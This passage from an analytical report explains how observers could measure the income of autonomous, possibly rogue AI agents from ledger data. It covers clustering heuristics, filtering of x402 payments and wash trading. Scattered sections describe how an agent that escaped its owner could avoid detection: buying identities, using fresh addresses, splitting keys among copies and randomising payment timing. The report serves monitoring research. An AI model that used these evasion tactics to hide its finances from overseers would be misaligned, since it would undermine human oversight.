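where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of agents on both. With lists of 1,000 and 800 agents and an overlap of 200, the estimate is 4,000. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. Rogue agents that avoid both lists break that assumption and are missing from the estimate. Tags copied from a registry break it too, because they increase the overlap and make the total look smaller.

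Some rogue agents might appear on a list anyway. An agent that sells services could register under a false description to attract customers, since registration doesn't require a real name. It could also buy an established identity, because feedback stays with the identity token when the token is transferred. The sale would leave a public record and erase the wallet address registered for the agent, so an observer could look for identities that changed owner and soon named a new wallet, though ordinary sales would look the same. An agent that registered while it had an owner and later escaped that owner's control would be the easiest to follow. If it kept the same wallet, its income would still be visible under the old label.

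### Labelled wallets as a comparison group

Labelled wallets can show what agents' finances normally look like, even if few of them belong to rogue agents. A researcher could keep only identities whose wallet differs from the owner's and whose service responds, then choose one wallet per operator. The resulting sample would be small, but it could show how much agents charge, how often customers pay them and how much of that income they spend on compute. It would probably overstate what an ordinary agent earns. Liu warns that the agents with readable files in his dataset tend to come from more active projects, because their operators chose to publish the information.

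Researchers can also use a comparison group to test methods for finding unlabelled agents. They can hide the labels, run the method and see how many known agents it finds. The test should include wallets that people control, because false alarms can outnumber real detections when rogue agents are rare. For example, if a method wrongly flags 1% of a million human wallets, it produces 10,000 false alarms, even if there are only 1,000 rogue agents to find. The method may also miss more rogue agents than the test suggests, since the known agents weren't trying to hide.

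Labelled wallets also help investigators interpret a rise in income. Suppose income at a set of suspected rogue wallets rises by 40% in three months. If labelled agents that do similar work also earn 40% more, the most likely cause is higher demand. If the labelled agents' income stays flat, whoever controls the suspected wallets may have found new customers, started a fraud or received money from a backer. They have more money to spend in either case, but investigators have more reason to trace the source of a rise that other agents don't share.

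## Grouping addresses under one controller

A label usually identifies one address, but an agent may earn money at that address, save it at another and pay its compute bill from somewhere else. To work out the agent's income, an observer has to find out which addresses have the same controller. The ledger doesn't record who owns an address, so analysts group addresses into clusters using traces that a common owner tends to leave.

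Grouping mistakes can make an income estimate too high or too low. A false split leaves one operator's addresses in separate clusters, so money the operator moves between them looks like payment from a customer. A false merge puts two operators' addresses in one cluster, so a sale between them looks like one operator moving its own money.

### Coins spent together on Bitcoin

Agents take most of their payments on Ethereum and similar networks, but the clustering rules for Bitcoin are older and have better published error rates. Bitcoin records separate coins of different sizes, and a payer must spend each coin whole. Suppose an agent has a coin of 0.3 bitcoin at address A and one of 0.4 at address B, and owes a server company 0.5. Its wallet software puts both coins into one transaction, sends 0.5 to the company and returns the remaining 0.2, less a fee, to a new address, C.

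The multi-input rule treats A and B as having the same controller, because somebody had to sign for both coins. If B later appears in a transaction with address D, D joins the cluster too. *Airdrops and Privacy* (2018) cites a finding that this rule alone identifies more than 69% of the addresses in the wallets of lightweight clients, which are apps that don't store the whole blockchain.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) attributes much of clustering's success to people who reuse addresses and to transactions that combine coins unnecessarily. An agent could avoid both habits, but if it never combined coins, it would struggle to make a payment larger than its largest coin.

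The rule fails when several people build one transaction together. In a CoinJoin, strangers combine their payments to hide whose coin went where. In a PayJoin, the recipient also contributes a coin, so the rule wrongly groups payer and recipient together. Exchanges pose a subtler problem because they control large pools of coins that they owe to customers. The rule may correctly identify one company as the holder of the keys, but counting all the coins in the cluster as that company's wealth would be wrong.

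Such errors matter most when police rely on clusters. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) examines the heuristic's use in law enforcement. *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method* (2025) describes clusters as guidance for investigators, who normally back them up with evidence from outside the blockchain.

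### Change addresses and runaway clusters

The multi-input rule can't group address C with the agent's other addresses until the agent spends from C and one of them in the same transaction. Before then, an analyst must guess which part of the payment was change. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed that an address used only once is probably a change address, since wallet software tends to create a new one each time. Change also usually isn't a round number, unlike the payment of 0.5, and the transaction that later spends it often has the same technical quirks as the first one.

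Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, tested 26 rules of this kind on 35.26 million transactions whose change addresses they could identify from later spending. If the agent in the example later spends coins from A and C together, the multi-input rule reveals that C was its change address. Most rules made few mistakes but found only 10% to 30% of the change. A machine-learning model that combined the rules found 82%, while mistaking 0.06% of payments for change. A simple vote among the rules found 39% at the same error rate.

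Even an error rate that low can ruin a clustering, because one wrong link joins everything on either side of it. If each link has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{no false merge in } n \text{ links}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, a cluster built from 1,000 links has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake.

Möser and Narayanan saw this happen when they applied their model to about 300 million transactions with unknown change. They set an even stricter error rate of 0.044%, which would still produce roughly 130,000 wrong links. One cluster grew to 223.9 million addresses and absorbed 113 of the 273 clusters they could match to known services, such as exchanges and gambling sites. They then blocked any merge between two clusters if the model gave a high probability that one had paid the other. With this block, they found only seven cases in which two known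 services had merged. Allowing an error rate of 1% raised the number to 60, even with the block.

The 2013 rule did worse without human supervision, merging 177 of the 273 known clusters into one. Meiklejohn and colleagues had warned that an analyst would need to step in to prevent this.

Better clustering also raised the measured flow of bitcoin from darknet markets to exchanges by 13.8%, because analysts could attribute more addresses to the markets. It lowered the estimate of bitcoin changing hands each day by 11.9%, because they could exclude more payments that people had made to themselves. Estimates of agent income could shift in either direction, since linking more addresses to an agent may add sales or show that apparent customers were the agent itself.

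The error rates may be higher for a rogue agent that is trying to hide. The test data came from wallets that reused addresses and so revealed which outputs were change, and Möser and Narayanan acknowledge that more careful users are less likely to appear in it. Their model also did well on 11,196 ransom payments, but victims presumably sent those, so we can learn little from this result about how criminals manage their own wallets.

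### Deposits, airdrops and permissions on Ethereum

Ethereum keeps balances rather than separate coins, so an ordinary transfer has one sender and leaves no change. The Bitcoin rules therefore don't apply, and analysts rely instead on how people use their addresses.

The best-known rule uses exchange deposits. An exchange gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards whatever arrives there to its own main address. If two addresses send money to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer. Exchanges don't publish their deposit addresses, so an analyst has to find them. *Tutela* (2022), which describes a tool for checking how private an Ethereum user's activity is, looks for addresses that receive an amount and soon forward nearly the same amount to an exchange. The analyst sets the maximum difference in amount and the maximum delay.

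The rule can merge addresses that have different controllers even when the analyst has identified the deposit address correctly. A seller may ask customers to pay straight into its deposit address at an exchange. The rule would then group those customers with one another and with any other address the seller deposits from, so an agent with fifty real customers could appear to be paying itself. *Tutela* overlooks this case when it says that any uncertainty in the resulting clusters must come from the search for deposit addresses.

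*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) used this rule, which it credits to a researcher named Victor, to group 6.8 million addresses into 1.4 million clusters, about five addresses each. The grouped addresses were only 2.93% of all Ethereum addresses in May 2023. The rule can't group an address that never sends money to an exchange.

Another rule uses airdrops, which are free distributions of tokens. People often claim an airdrop with many addresses to get a larger share, then send all the tokens to one address to sell them. The rule merges the addresses that claimed with the one that collected, but it wrongly groups strangers if the collector is a trader who bought their tokens. Airdrops can also link addresses across blockchains. *Airdrops and Privacy* studied Clam, an airdrop that recipients had to claim with their existing Bitcoin, Litecoin or Dogecoin keys. If they then spent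 Clam coins from several addresses in one transaction, they also revealed a link between their addresses on the original chain.

The self-authorisation rule groups addresses using spending permissions. A token holder can allow another address to spend some of their tokens, and usually gives this permission to a smart contract, such as a trading service. If the permission instead goes to an ordinary address with a private key, the rule treats both addresses as the holder's. This is unreliable for agents, because a holder may use the same kind of permission to give an agent a spending limit. The rule would then put the holder's savings and the agent's earnings in the same cluster.

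### First funders, fee payers and timing

Xiong and colleagues flagged fake reviewers using the first-funder rule, which assumes that addresses have the same owner if their first ether came from the same source. They also traced funding back through several steps. If A first funds B, and B first funds C, they put B and C in the same funding tree. They treated identical addresses on different chains as one, so a tree could extend across chains.

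This method could recover the family tree of agents that copy themselves, as long as each agent gives its copies their starting money. Addresses in the same tree would not necessarily have the same controller, because a copy with its own private key could stop following its parent's instructions.

Shared funding is stronger evidence of a single controller when the addresses also behave alike. Xiong and colleagues found 80 reviewer wallets that one operator had funded through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no transactions afterward. For 56 of them, the full history was eight transactions followed by ten consecutive reviews. Eighty unrelated people could conceivably use the same funding service, but they would be very unlikely to behave this similarly as well.

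Exchanges remain the main weakness of the first-funder rule because they have many unrelated customers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study of x402 payments between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced the USDC that funded each payer but ignored any link through an exchange or another widely shared service. They counted a funder only if nearly all the addresses it funded belonged to one group that paid the same recipient.

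This prevents many false merges but causes some false splits. Three wallets in the data got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so the funding rule couldn't link them. But all three made their last payment within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025, which strongly suggests that one operator switched them off.

Timing can also mislead, because an airdrop deadline, a price change or the launch of a new platform can make thousands of unrelated people act on the same day. In one of the largest clusters Ling and colleagues found, 70% of the payers made their first payment on a single day. A script could have started them all, or a platform could have opened to customers that day. Ling and colleagues therefore treat synchronised starts as supporting evidence for a cluster they have already found through its funding.

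A shared fee payer is weak evidence too. Facilitators, the intermediaries that submit x402 payments, usually also pay the gas. Coinbase's facilitator handled 63.5% of the payments in the study, so merging all the addresses whose gas it paid would treat most of the market as one operator. Ling and colleagues leave facilitators out of their payment graph for this reason. The evidence is stronger if an address pays gas for only a handful of others and has no business reason to do so.

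Facilitators also weaken the first-funder rule. When a facilitator pays an agent's fees, the agent never needs ether, so there may be no first ether transfer to trace. The analyst can trace the first USDC the agent received instead, but if the agent started with an empty wallet, that USDC may have come from its first customer.

### An example with six addresses

Suppose Alice's agent uses three addresses and has one customer, Bob. It spends $50 a month on compute and other running costs. The ledger shows the following transfers for one month:

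| Address | Who uses it | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Alice's agent | First ether from H; receives $60 from B, $30 from A2 and $40 from A3; sends some savings to D |
| A2 | Alice's agent | Sends $30 to A1 and some savings to D |
| A3 | Alice's agent | First ether from a different exchange; sends $40 to A1 |
| B | Bob | First ether from H; pays A1 $60 |
| D | An exchange, for Alice's account | Forwards everything to H |
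| H | The same exchange | Main address, which also pays out customers' withdrawals |

The deposit rule correctly merges A1 and A2, because both send money to D. If the analyst forgets to exclude the exchange, the first-funder rule then merges A1 with B, because Alice and Bob both withdrew ether from H. Neither rule finds A3. The income estimate depends heavily on which rules the analyst uses:

| Clustering | Addresses in the agent's cluster | Apparent external revenue | Self-funding ratio |
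|---|---|---|---|
| None | A1 | $130 | 2.6 |
| Deposit rule | A1, A2 | $100 | 2.0 |
| Deposit rule plus first-funder rule, exchange included | A1, A2, B | $40 | 0.8 |
| True ownership | A1, A2, A3 | $60 | 1.2 |

An analyst who applies both rules wrongly concludes that the agent can't cover its costs, because the estimate leaves out the only real sale and the remaining $40 is the agent's own money. Excluding the exchange restores the sale but raises the estimate to $100, which is too high. To link A3 to A1, the analyst would need another clue, such as the two addresses repeatedly moving money within seconds of each other.

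### Wallet providers, fresh addresses and shared keys

Some companies hold the keys for their customers' agents and top up all the wallets from one treasury. On the ledger, the wallets of such a provider's five thousand customers can look like they belong to a single operator. Ling and colleagues point out that a legitimate provider and a wash-trading operation fund their wallets in the same pattern.

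Ling and colleagues' rule usually avoids this mistake because a provider's customers buy from many different sellers. It could still fail if the provider also sells the service that most of its customers' agents use. The source they cite for the ordinary treasury arrangement is the product page of lnpay, a payment gateway whose wallets also form the largest cluster in their data. They therefore don't claim that each cluster has a single controller. Where the money goes after a payment can be better evidence, because a provider has no obvious reason to send a seller's income back to the treasury that funded the buyers.

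The right grouping also depends on what the observer means by control. A provider that holds the keys to its customers' wallets can freeze all of them, so treating them as one cluster makes sense for someone who wants to stop a payment. Someone estimating income needs to know which customer's agent earned the money, and that information may exist only in the provider's records.

An agent can cause the opposite problem by opening a new address for every task. If it does 200 jobs a month at $2 each, it earns $400, enough to cover a $300 compute bill. But the ledger shows 200 sellers with $2 each, none of which looks able to support itself. The agent must eventually combine the money or pay its bill in small pieces. If its server company gives each customer a separate payment address, the agent's payments all go to that address, and an analyst can link them in the same way as exchange deposits.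 If all customers share one address, the agent's payments look like those of 200 separate customers.

A marketplace can separate an agent's wallets even when the agent isn't trying to hide the connection. Xiong and colleagues found 669 reviews on Base with a reference to an x402 payment. For 668 of them, the money went to one escrow contract, which holds a customer's payment until the agent finishes the job and then releases it to an address chosen for that job. None of the addresses paid this way matched a wallet listed in the agent registry. An analyst who started from the registered wallet and looked for related addresses could easily miss all this income.

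Copies of an agent also complicate grouping. If a thousand copies use one private key, the ledger shows one address with a growing income, as it would for one successful agent. If each copy has its own key, an observer can see their separate earnings but has to work out which wallets belong to copies of the same agent. Several copies may also each hold part of a key, so that none can spend the money alone. Anyone who has a whole key can give it to someone else without leaving a trace on the ledger.

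An analyst who wants to know whether the whole population supports itself doesn't need to establish whether each copy makes its own decisions. Payments between copies don't help the population cover its costs either way, so it is enough to know that the wallets belong to the same family. Funding records may show this, provided the analyst has excluded exchanges and wallet providers.

### Telling AI agents from people and scripts

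Even grouping addresses correctly doesn't show what is making the decisions. If an address pays a tenth of a cent to a weather service every minute, the payments could come from an AI agent, a phone app or a short script, which an AI agent may have written and left running.

Analysts can look for differences in behaviour. Ling and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on x402 payers, to separate real demand from payments that operators had manufactured. They did not test whether an AI was in charge, but their results show how hard that would be to determine.

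The first measure was how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where zero means a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of publicly advertised services and 0.08 for payers whose activity was provably circular. If we pick one payer at random from each group, the payer of advertised services scores higher about 85% of the time. The figure drops to 78% when the comparison group is the wider set of operator clusters. A daily rhythm suggests that the demand ultimately comes from people, but the payer could still be an AI agent, because an agent that works for office staff would be busiest during office hours. A rogue agent that trades around the clock would look like a payer with circular activity on this measure.

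For the second test, seven people each judged 500 payers as organic, non-organic or ambiguous, using summaries of their behaviour. A clear majority agreed on 438 of them and judged 280 of those non-organic. Ling and colleagues then trained three types of model on nine features, such as the number of payments, the average amount and the number of active days. The best model found 84% of the non-organic payers, and 89% of those it flagged were non-organic according to the judges. These figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 19% of the organic payers.

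The human judgements are the weak point because nobody knew the true answer for any of these payers. The judges saw much the same information as the models, so the accuracy figures measure how well a model matches the judges. If the judges wrongly assume that regular, tiny payments are fake, the model will learn the same mistake. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that real AI agents also make regular, tiny payments.

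A fair test of whether payments can reveal an AI agent would need wallets whose controllers the researchers already know. They could give the same jobs to AI agents, simple scripts and people, record every call to an AI model, and see whether a classifier can distinguish the wallets using only their payments. They would also have to test the classifier on agents trying to avoid detection, since an agent can easily add a random delay before each payment.

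## Counting payments and removing manufactured ones

The largest public record of payments made by software comes from the x402 protocol. This record mostly covers what software spends. It shows what an agent earns only where an agent controls the receiving address, and many recipients are ordinary companies. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* mentions Firecrawl, which charges one cent per web-scraping query, and Freepik, which sells image generation. When an agent pays either of them, a company earns the money.

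Much of the record is also wash trading, in which an operator pays itself to make activity look larger. Estimating agent income from x402 requires removing those payments and then working out which of the remaining recipients are agents. Research so far has mostly dealt with the first step.

### From request to settlement

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. The payment takes four steps:

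1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and an address to pay.
2. The agent signs an authorisation to move 0.01 USDC from its own address to the seller's, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
3. A facilitator checks the authorisation, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas fee.
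4. The USDC contract moves the money and logs an event called AuthorizationUsed. The seller then delivers the forecast.

Jin and colleagues, who also read bug reports from projects that combine agents with blockchains, found one program that checked the buyer's authorisation and did the paid work but never collected the money.

The payer is whoever signed the authorisation, and the recipient is whoever gets the USDC. The ledger lists the facilitator's address as the sender of the transaction, so treating senders as buyers would wrongly attribute all purchases to a few dozen facilitators.

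As Hodge (2026) points out in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, none of these steps requires an AI.

Faking payments is also cheap. The facilitator pays the gas, so an operator can pass the same dollar between its own wallets a million times and still have it. The operator may benefit because public indices such as x402scan rank services by number of completed payments, and promoters of some crypto tokens rely on high payment counts.

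### Finding x402 payments on the ledger

Ling and colleagues, the source of several clustering methods described earlier, tried to measure how much x402 activity could be real. Their study covered 280 days on Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

The exchange between the agent and the seller's server happens off the blockchain, so the researchers had to recognise x402 payments by their traces. They required both an AuthorizationUsed event and a sender on a list of known facilitators. Either test alone gives a far larger total:

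| Rule | Value over 280 days |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer from an address that ever submitted an authorised payment | $42.3 billion |
| Every transfer with an AuthorizationUsed event | $772 million |
| Transfers with the event, sent by a listed facilitator | $44.1 million |

The top figure is so high because some of the same addresses also move company treasuries and trading funds. The middle one includes large transfers that use signed authorisations but are unrelated to web requests. 136,708,672 payments pass both tests. On Solana, where USDC logs no such event, a looser rule found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million, which are counted separately.

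The facilitator list comes from two separately maintained directories, which agree on 29 of its 30 entries. A count based on this list would miss payments through any facilitator that neither directory lists, and any customer who pays an agent with an ordinary USDC transfer.

### Why the usual signs of fakery fail

Investigators who look for wash trading on crypto exchanges and art markets rely on behaviour that seems odd for a human trader, such as payments at fixed intervals or in identical amounts. An honest agent may behave the same way, because it buys at a fixed price on a fixed schedule. A shared funding source doesn't prove much either, since wallet providers also fund their customers' agents this way.

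Ling and colleagues therefore ask where the money ends up, and in particular whether a seller's revenue returns to the wallet that funded its buyers. They call this test value closure. A normal x402 payment creates no such loop, because the facilitator only passes the payment on to the seller. The researchers traced the transfers that gave payers their money, the x402 payments themselves, and the later transfers out of the recipients' addresses. They grouped the addresses into clusters, mainly by shared funding, and sorted every payment into one of three tiers:

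| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address pays itself, or the payment is inside a cluster that no money leaves | 21.20% | $23,862,638 | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7,423,344 | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | $12,835,402 | 29.09% |

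Nearly all the fictitious payments were self-payments. The three wallets that stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025 paid themselves about 27.1 million times. Four closed clusters made the remaining fictitious payments, moving $779,489 only among their own addresses.

The average payment was about 82 cents in the fictitious tier, 9 cents in the internal tier and 63 cents in the unattributed tier. A filter that removes only fictitious payments cuts more than half of the dollars but only slightly more than a fifth of the payments. Estimates of how much of x402 is fake therefore depend on whether an analyst counts payments or dollars.

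### How much could be independent

Removing only the payments that the ledger proves fictitious leaves $20,258,746, the study's ceiling for independent value. This figure includes every internal payment because any of them could reflect real purchases. For example, a wallet provider's customers might pay it by card while it records their purchases as transfers between its own wallets. Removing the internal payments as well lowers the ceiling to $12.8 million.

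The study's lower figure is $187,861, the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public directory of x402 sellers. It isn't a guaranteed minimum, because an operator that funded its fake buyers through an exchange could leave no link to them, and their purchases would then count as independent. The figure also leaves out payments to genuine sellers that never joined the directory.

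The two figures give very different estimates of how many agents could support themselves. If agents had received all the independent money and each had running costs of $350 a month, as in the earlier example, the lower figure would have supported about 57 agents over the 280 days, and the ceiling about 6,200. For either figure, the true number is presumably lower, because companies received some of the money.

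By majority vote, the models described earlier, which were trained on human judgements, flagged 88% of the 457,400 payers in the unattributed tier as resembling operators that manufacture payments. But the models would repeat any mistakes in those judgements, and the 88% is a share of payers, not dollars.

The internal tier depends on the researchers' clusters, which could be wrong. When Ling and colleagues treated every internal cluster supported only by shared funding as independent, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments fell from 84.98% to 72.38%. When they instead ignored the largest cluster, it fell to 61.90%. In both tests, most payments still didn't show independent demand. The ledger can't show whether a seller delivered anything, and the researchers make no claim about what any operator intended.

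### A seller that refunded its buyers' backer

The wallets in the largest cluster pay an address advertised by lnpay, the payment gateway mentioned earlier. A funding wallet put in 10,000 USDC and gave 337 other wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to that address, totaling $415,765, and bought nothing from outside sellers. The address then sent $408,848, or 98.34% of its receipts, back to the funding wallet. Giving 337 wallets even 40 USDC each takes more than 13,000 USDC, so the funder must have reused returned money or added more.

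The hundreds of wallets that paid lnpay's address over $400,000 appear to belong to one group rather than to independent customers. They received $1,261,430 through x402, all but $314 of it from other wallets in the group. The payments count as internal, not fictitious, because the remaining $6,917 did leave the group. Payments from any real customers who pay lnpay elsewhere would not appear in these transfers.

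Ling and colleagues measure this kind of exaggeration with an inflation factor, which is a cluster's total payments divided by the number of payments that go outside it. In a cluster around a service called ainalyst, four wallets made about 8.9 million payments, of which 1,139 went outside the cluster, so the factor is roughly 7,800. The service's address funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later.

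### What sellers earned

In June 2026, Coinbase's directory contained 25,163 listings with a payment option on Base, but these used only 811 recipient addresses. Two operators that generate listings from templates accounted for 77% of the directory and had earned about $2,234 between them.

Of the 811 advertised recipients, 624 had ever received a payment, 249 had earned $10 or more, and 97 had earned $100 or more. Only about one in eight had therefore earned at least a third of one month's $300 compute bill. These are lifetime totals, and a few sellers reached $10 only because of money from outside x402. The median among the 624 was $3.96.

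The biggest earners are mostly addresses at the centre of fictitious or internal clusters. Advertised services received $13.3 million in total, but only $187,861 (1.4%) came from unlinked payers. Total receipts therefore overstate this measure of independent revenue about seventyfold, even though every seller counted has a public listing and has received real USDC.

The same sorting can help judge a single agent. Suppose an agent's address received $500 in a month. Of this, $200 came from the address itself, $180 from wallets that share a funder with it, and $120 from payers with no visible link to it. The agent's running costs were $350.

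| Payments counted as revenue | Revenue | Self-funding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | $500 | 1.43 |
| All except self-payments | $300 | 0.86 |
| Only those from payers with no visible link | $120 | 0.34 |

The observer may not know whether the shared funder is the agent's creator or an ordinary wallet provider. But the agent fails to cover its costs in either case, so a wide range of earnings estimates can sometimes be enough to tell whether an agent supports itself.

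### The price of faking it

Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in gas, or a quarter of a cent each. The facilitators would pay this, not the operators. The estimate comes from 39 transactions in June 2026 and is probably too high. The researchers' larger sample of 612 transactions, spread across facilitators and months, gave a total of $142,996 because gas was cheaper during the busiest months. At either figure, payments are so cheap to produce that their count is weak evidence of demand.

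Coinbase's facilitator, the largest on Base, introduced a fee for each payment on 1 January 2026. Daily payments fell by about 684,000 and stayed low, the largest sustained fall in the data. This is what we would expect if many payments were made only because they were free. A fee of a tenth of a cent would have cost lnpay's cluster about $31,500, more than four times the $6,917 that left the cluster.

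The timing doesn't prove that the fee caused the fall, because several operators also wound down their wallets in January and the study can't separate the two effects. Operators can cause large falls without any change in price. When the three self-paying wallets stopped in November, the daily count dropped by about 1.8 million.

Payment counts also rose while the number of payers fell:

| Month | Active payers | Payments per payer |
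|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

Payments rose to 64.3 million in November, but the number of payers fell by a third. A growing agent population would more likely raise the number of payers, although an operator can easily inflate that number too by opening new wallets.

Transfer counts later rose again. On 9 June, one payer began sending money to one recipient, which raised the daily count by about 395,000. In the week of 17 August, x402 had 8.7 million transfers, its highest weekly count of 2026, according to Cryptopolitan (2026). They were worth $367,950 in total, or about four cents each.

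### Other totals, and who published them

Most other estimates come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. TRM Labs, Hodge's employer, sells monitoring and compliance tools, and he concludes in his article that agent payments will need more of both. Chainalysis, whose figures appeared in several news reports, sells blockchain analysis. Visa, which paid for the study it did with the data company Artemis, runs a card network and contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival to x402. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in crypto companies and warns in its disclaimer that some of its information comes from companies in its portfolio. The numbers may still be right, but readers have reason to check what each firm counted.

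Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reported Chainalysis's June figure of over 100 million payments on Base. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* gave the October figure of more than 138 million. The main totals compare as follows:

| Source | Networks | Period | Payments | Value before filtering | Value after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
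| Ling and colleagues | Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $20.3 million at most |
| Hodge, TRM Labs | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa and Artemis | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million after filtering | Not in the summary | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 | No filter described |
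| BTC-ECHO, citing Chainalysis | Base | May 2025 to September 2026 | Over 138 million | No total given | No total given |

The Chainalysis total is surprisingly low for its period. The payments that Ling and colleagues counted and those that Jin and colleagues counted in a later month already total more than 148 million on Base. Chainalysis presumably used a narrower definition or removed some payments, but the news reports don't explain its method. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish report on the same research, stresses that the figure counts payments, not users or dollars.

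Jin and colleagues found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers in their month of data, and took this as a sign of a broad market. The average seller received $7.58, far less than it costs to run an agent. Their average of 388,000 payments a day is close to the jump that the single pair caused in June. If that pair was still active in July, it could account for many of those payments.

The widest disagreement is among three figures that Levine presents for the same 30 days. The highest, $24 million, is Bloomberg's figure from the protocol's website, x402.org. Data from the analytics firm Allium show about $3 million. A filter by Lucas Shin of Artemis, which flags wallets that pay themselves or pass money in circles, reduces the total to $1.6 million.

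The $24 million figure may be out of date. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives it for July 2026, along with about 75 million payments, and Tessa Vaughn of Forkast also reports 75.41 million payments in 30 days. That is more than six times the number Jin and colleagues counted on Base in roughly the same month. It is much closer to the 64.3 million payments on Base alone in November 2025. If the website was still showing an old total, part of the gap between $24 million and $3 million comes from comparing different months.

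Visa's $15.0 million works out at about $1.3 million a month, which is fairly close to Levine's $1.6 million. But both figures rely on Artemis, so neither independently confirms the other. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret to stop projects from evading them, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. That may help the filter work, but it prevents outsiders from checking it. The filter flagged an average of 64% of payments between November 2025 and February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%, whereas Vaughn's article gives a figure of about 50%.

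Artemis's filter also seems more lenient than the three-tier method. Visa's total still includes 109.6 million payments after filtering, while Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million unattributed ones on Base. Visa covers more networks, but adding all 49.5 million of Solana's payments to the Base figure would give only 70 million. Artemis probably keeps many payments that the three-tier method would classify as internal.

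Even a perfect x402 total would leave out agents' other payments. The public dataset documented in Dune's *Agentic Payments* includes MPP payments that settle on a blockchain but not those that settle elsewhere. Agents' card payments don't appear in such data either.

### Do refilled wallets show real use?

Chainalysis also found that 70.6% of wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. It takes these refills as evidence that use has gone beyond one-off trials. BTC-ECHO reports that the median time between funding and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

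Wash trading could produce the same pattern, because an operator has to keep its paying wallets supplied with money. Ling and colleagues found that payers in fictitious and internal clusters were the most likely to persist. Only about 2% of them were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all payers. Chainalysis counted only wallets that had paid on at least two days, so its sample excludes most one-off customers and keeps most of the wash traders.

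A refill is also weak evidence that an agent funds itself, because the money could come from an owner who sets a weekly budget just as easily as from the agent's own sales at another address.

### Looking for agents among the buyers

Hodge tries to estimate how much of the spending comes from AI agents. He starts with the $52.7 million in x402 payments and removes self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This leaves $25.62 million, which he treats as likely commerce.

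Hodge then applies two tests to the payers. Under the permissive test, a payer counts as an agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. Under the strict test, the pattern must also last for months, and the payer must either appear in the ERC-8004 agent registry or have bought from more than one seller. The tests put the agents' share between 0.6% and 7.5%, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. He also says agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026.

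His filter for likely commerce can err in both directions. As he describes it, lnpay's 337 paying wallets could pass, since they don't pay themselves and number far more than ten. A new seller with nine genuine customers would fail.

The requirement for varied amounts is also doubtful. Hodge assumes that an agent explores different products, while a script keeps buying the same one. He concedes that the requirement could miss single-purpose agents, such as one that buys the same market data every hour. A simple script that picks from a price list would also pass the permissive test.

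Even a perfect version of the test would find only the agents that spend money, not the ones that earn it. The nearest attempt to find the earners is the work described earlier, in which Xiong and colleagues matched x402 payments to registered agents. Payments have also become harder to trace. Hodge finds that much of the spending in the first half of 2026 went to a single payment contract, and that spending on AI services later passed through a router, which forwards payments to other sellers. Someone who traces payments only as far as the router can see what buyers spent, but not which agent, if any, earned the money.

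An agent with only a few good customers might not appear in x402 totals. Three clients who each sent it $200 a month by ordinary USDC transfer would more than cover its $350 running costs. But no facilitator would submit those payments, so every x402 total would omit them, even before researchers applied any filter for wash trading or test for agents.

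## Agent tokens, treasuries and platform revenue claims

Some of the largest sums that people associate with AI agents are not agent income. In January 2025, the token of an agent called Eliza reached a market value of $2.7 billion, which depended on what traders would pay for the token. A year later Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people launch agents and their tokens, put the "agentic GDP" of its agents at $479 million. That total consists mostly of other people's money that the agents moved.

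### How a token gets its price

An agent token is a tradable crypto token associated with an AI agent or agent platform. Coin Bureau notes that an agent can use Virtuals' wallets and take paid jobs without issuing a token, and a token can trade heavily while its agent sells nothing.

According to Forkast, a creator pays 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, to launch a token on Virtuals. The new token first trades on a bonding curve, a smart contract that raises the price with every purchase and lowers it with every sale. At a threshold of about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates" to a trading pool on Uniswap, an exchange built from smart contracts.

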